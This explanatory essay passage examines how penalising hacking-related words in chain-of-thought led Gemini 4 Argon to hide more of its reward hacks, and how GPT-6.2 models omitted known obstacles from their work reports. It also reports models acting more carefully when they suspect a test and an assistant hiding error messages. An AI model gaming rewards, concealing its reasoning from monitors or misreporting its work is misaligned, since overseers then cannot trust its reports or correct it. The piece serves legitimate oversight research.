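Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Someone who monitored only those words would have concluded that the penalty was working. But features of the model's solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

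These percentages measure different things, so it helps to put them on one scale. Suppose the model hacked 100 times in some number of tasks at the start, and that hacks increased by the same 26% as the features that go with them:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks in total | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |

Under these assumptions, the number of hacks the model didn't mention quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only a tenth. Its use of hacking vocabulary fell much more, perhaps because it also used fewer such words when it did mention a hack.

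The penalty was automatic rather than human feedback, and no person mistook a hack for honest work. The result still bears on human feedback because the learner faced the same kind of incentive. When a training signal depends only on an account of the behaviour, the learner can raise J_obs, the return as it appears to the trainer, by changing the account without improving the behaviour. A person who marked an agent down whenever it admitted to a shortcut would give it a similar reason to stop admitting to shortcuts. The effect may not be as large with human raters, who are less consistent than an automatic penalty and may give credit for candour.

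Google also had a comparable run, close to a control group, in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google's disclosure is therefore the most informative one about cause. But this is a single comparison involving a small run that did not contribute to any production model, and the two runs may have differed in other ways.

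Other developers have made related mistakes. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that three of Anthropic's models had their reasoning exposed to graders in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. OpenAI scanned its past training runs with an automatic detector, found that it too had accidentally graded reasoning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. OpenAI's conclusion is compatible with Google's result, because a grader that can see the reasoning does not necessarily penalise anything in it, and light pressure in a few episodes may have much less effect than a penalty aimed specifically at hacking.

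In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that developers might overlook a model gaming its tests, or mistake bad behaviour for an accident because the model's reasoning was misleading. It adds that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on the model's reasoning, which limits the harm in that case.

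Reading the learner's reasoning gives a trainer a fuller view only as long as the reasoning stays informative, and rewarding or penalising what it contains can make it less informative. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. The monitors read both the reasoning and the actions of Google's agents, so Google deliberately keeps one of the observers with the best view out of training. Evidence that the learner can't easily rewrite, such as the final state of a file, should be safer to reward.

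### Obstacles left out of reports

OpenAI released the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

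The word "known" indicates that the model had information the reader of its report lacked, which makes the case relevant to a trainer with a partial view. The behaviour resembles that of the assistant that hid error messages during a software installation, and ratings based only on the final reports could encourage both.

The tests measured only how often such behaviour occurred, so they do not show whether it arose this way. Another possible explanation is brevity. OpenAI says that both models need fewer output tokens, the word fragments in which models write, and a model that has learned to be brief might omit obstacles along with other details. A new model also differs from its predecessor in many other ways. To show that the raters' limited view caused the behaviour, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical versions, one on ratings of the report alone and one on ratings of the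 report together with the full record of the work.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can evidently mention obstacles when told to, but this doesn't show where the habit of omitting them came from.

Tests may also misjudge how often models omit things from their reports in ordinary use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and OpenAI had already listed such awareness as one limitation of its alignment tests in the card for GPT-6 Astra. If a model reports more carefully when it suspects a test, the true rate of omissions is higher than the measured rate. OpenAI does add new tests when it finds new problems. For example, its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking covered two behaviours that it had classed as deceptive in GPT-5.1 Thinking, including using a calculator tool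 to avoid giving citations.

### How much training still depends on human labels

How much these problems matter in practice depends partly on how much of a current model's training comes from people. Developers name the kinds of data and methods they use but give few quantities. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores companies on openness, records Google's statement that its later training data included human preferences and examples of instructions and tool use. The project scored Google zero on disclosing how it acquired its data. Google's 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon names supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Mowshowitz complains that its account of the training is vague. OpenAI's 2025 post describes an initial stage in which the model imitates responses written by people or existing models, followed by training on a mixture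 of reward signals.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of training that rests on human labels rather than automatic checks and AI graders. Such a figure could also understate the influence of human labels. Suppose people make 10,000 comparisons, and a reward model trained on them then scores 10 million responses. People made about 0.1% of the judgments, but every score derives from their comparisons. If they saw only the final answers, what they missed affects all 10 million scores. The same applies to an AI grader that learned its standards from human ratings.

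Automatic checks can also give an incomplete view. In the programming experiment with hurried judges, the automatic reward was based on only two easy tests. However, an automatic check can run on every response without fatigue, and developers can state exactly what it examines.

It is also unclear how much of an agent's work human raters see. An agent may run hundreds of commands and then write a one-paragraph summary, and a rater might receive both or only the summary. Developers evidently keep fuller records, since OpenAI automatically monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, and Google's monitors cover actions as well as reasoning. But these systems are designed to detect dangerous behaviour, so they don't show what a rater saw when labelling training data, or whether the rater had time to read it.
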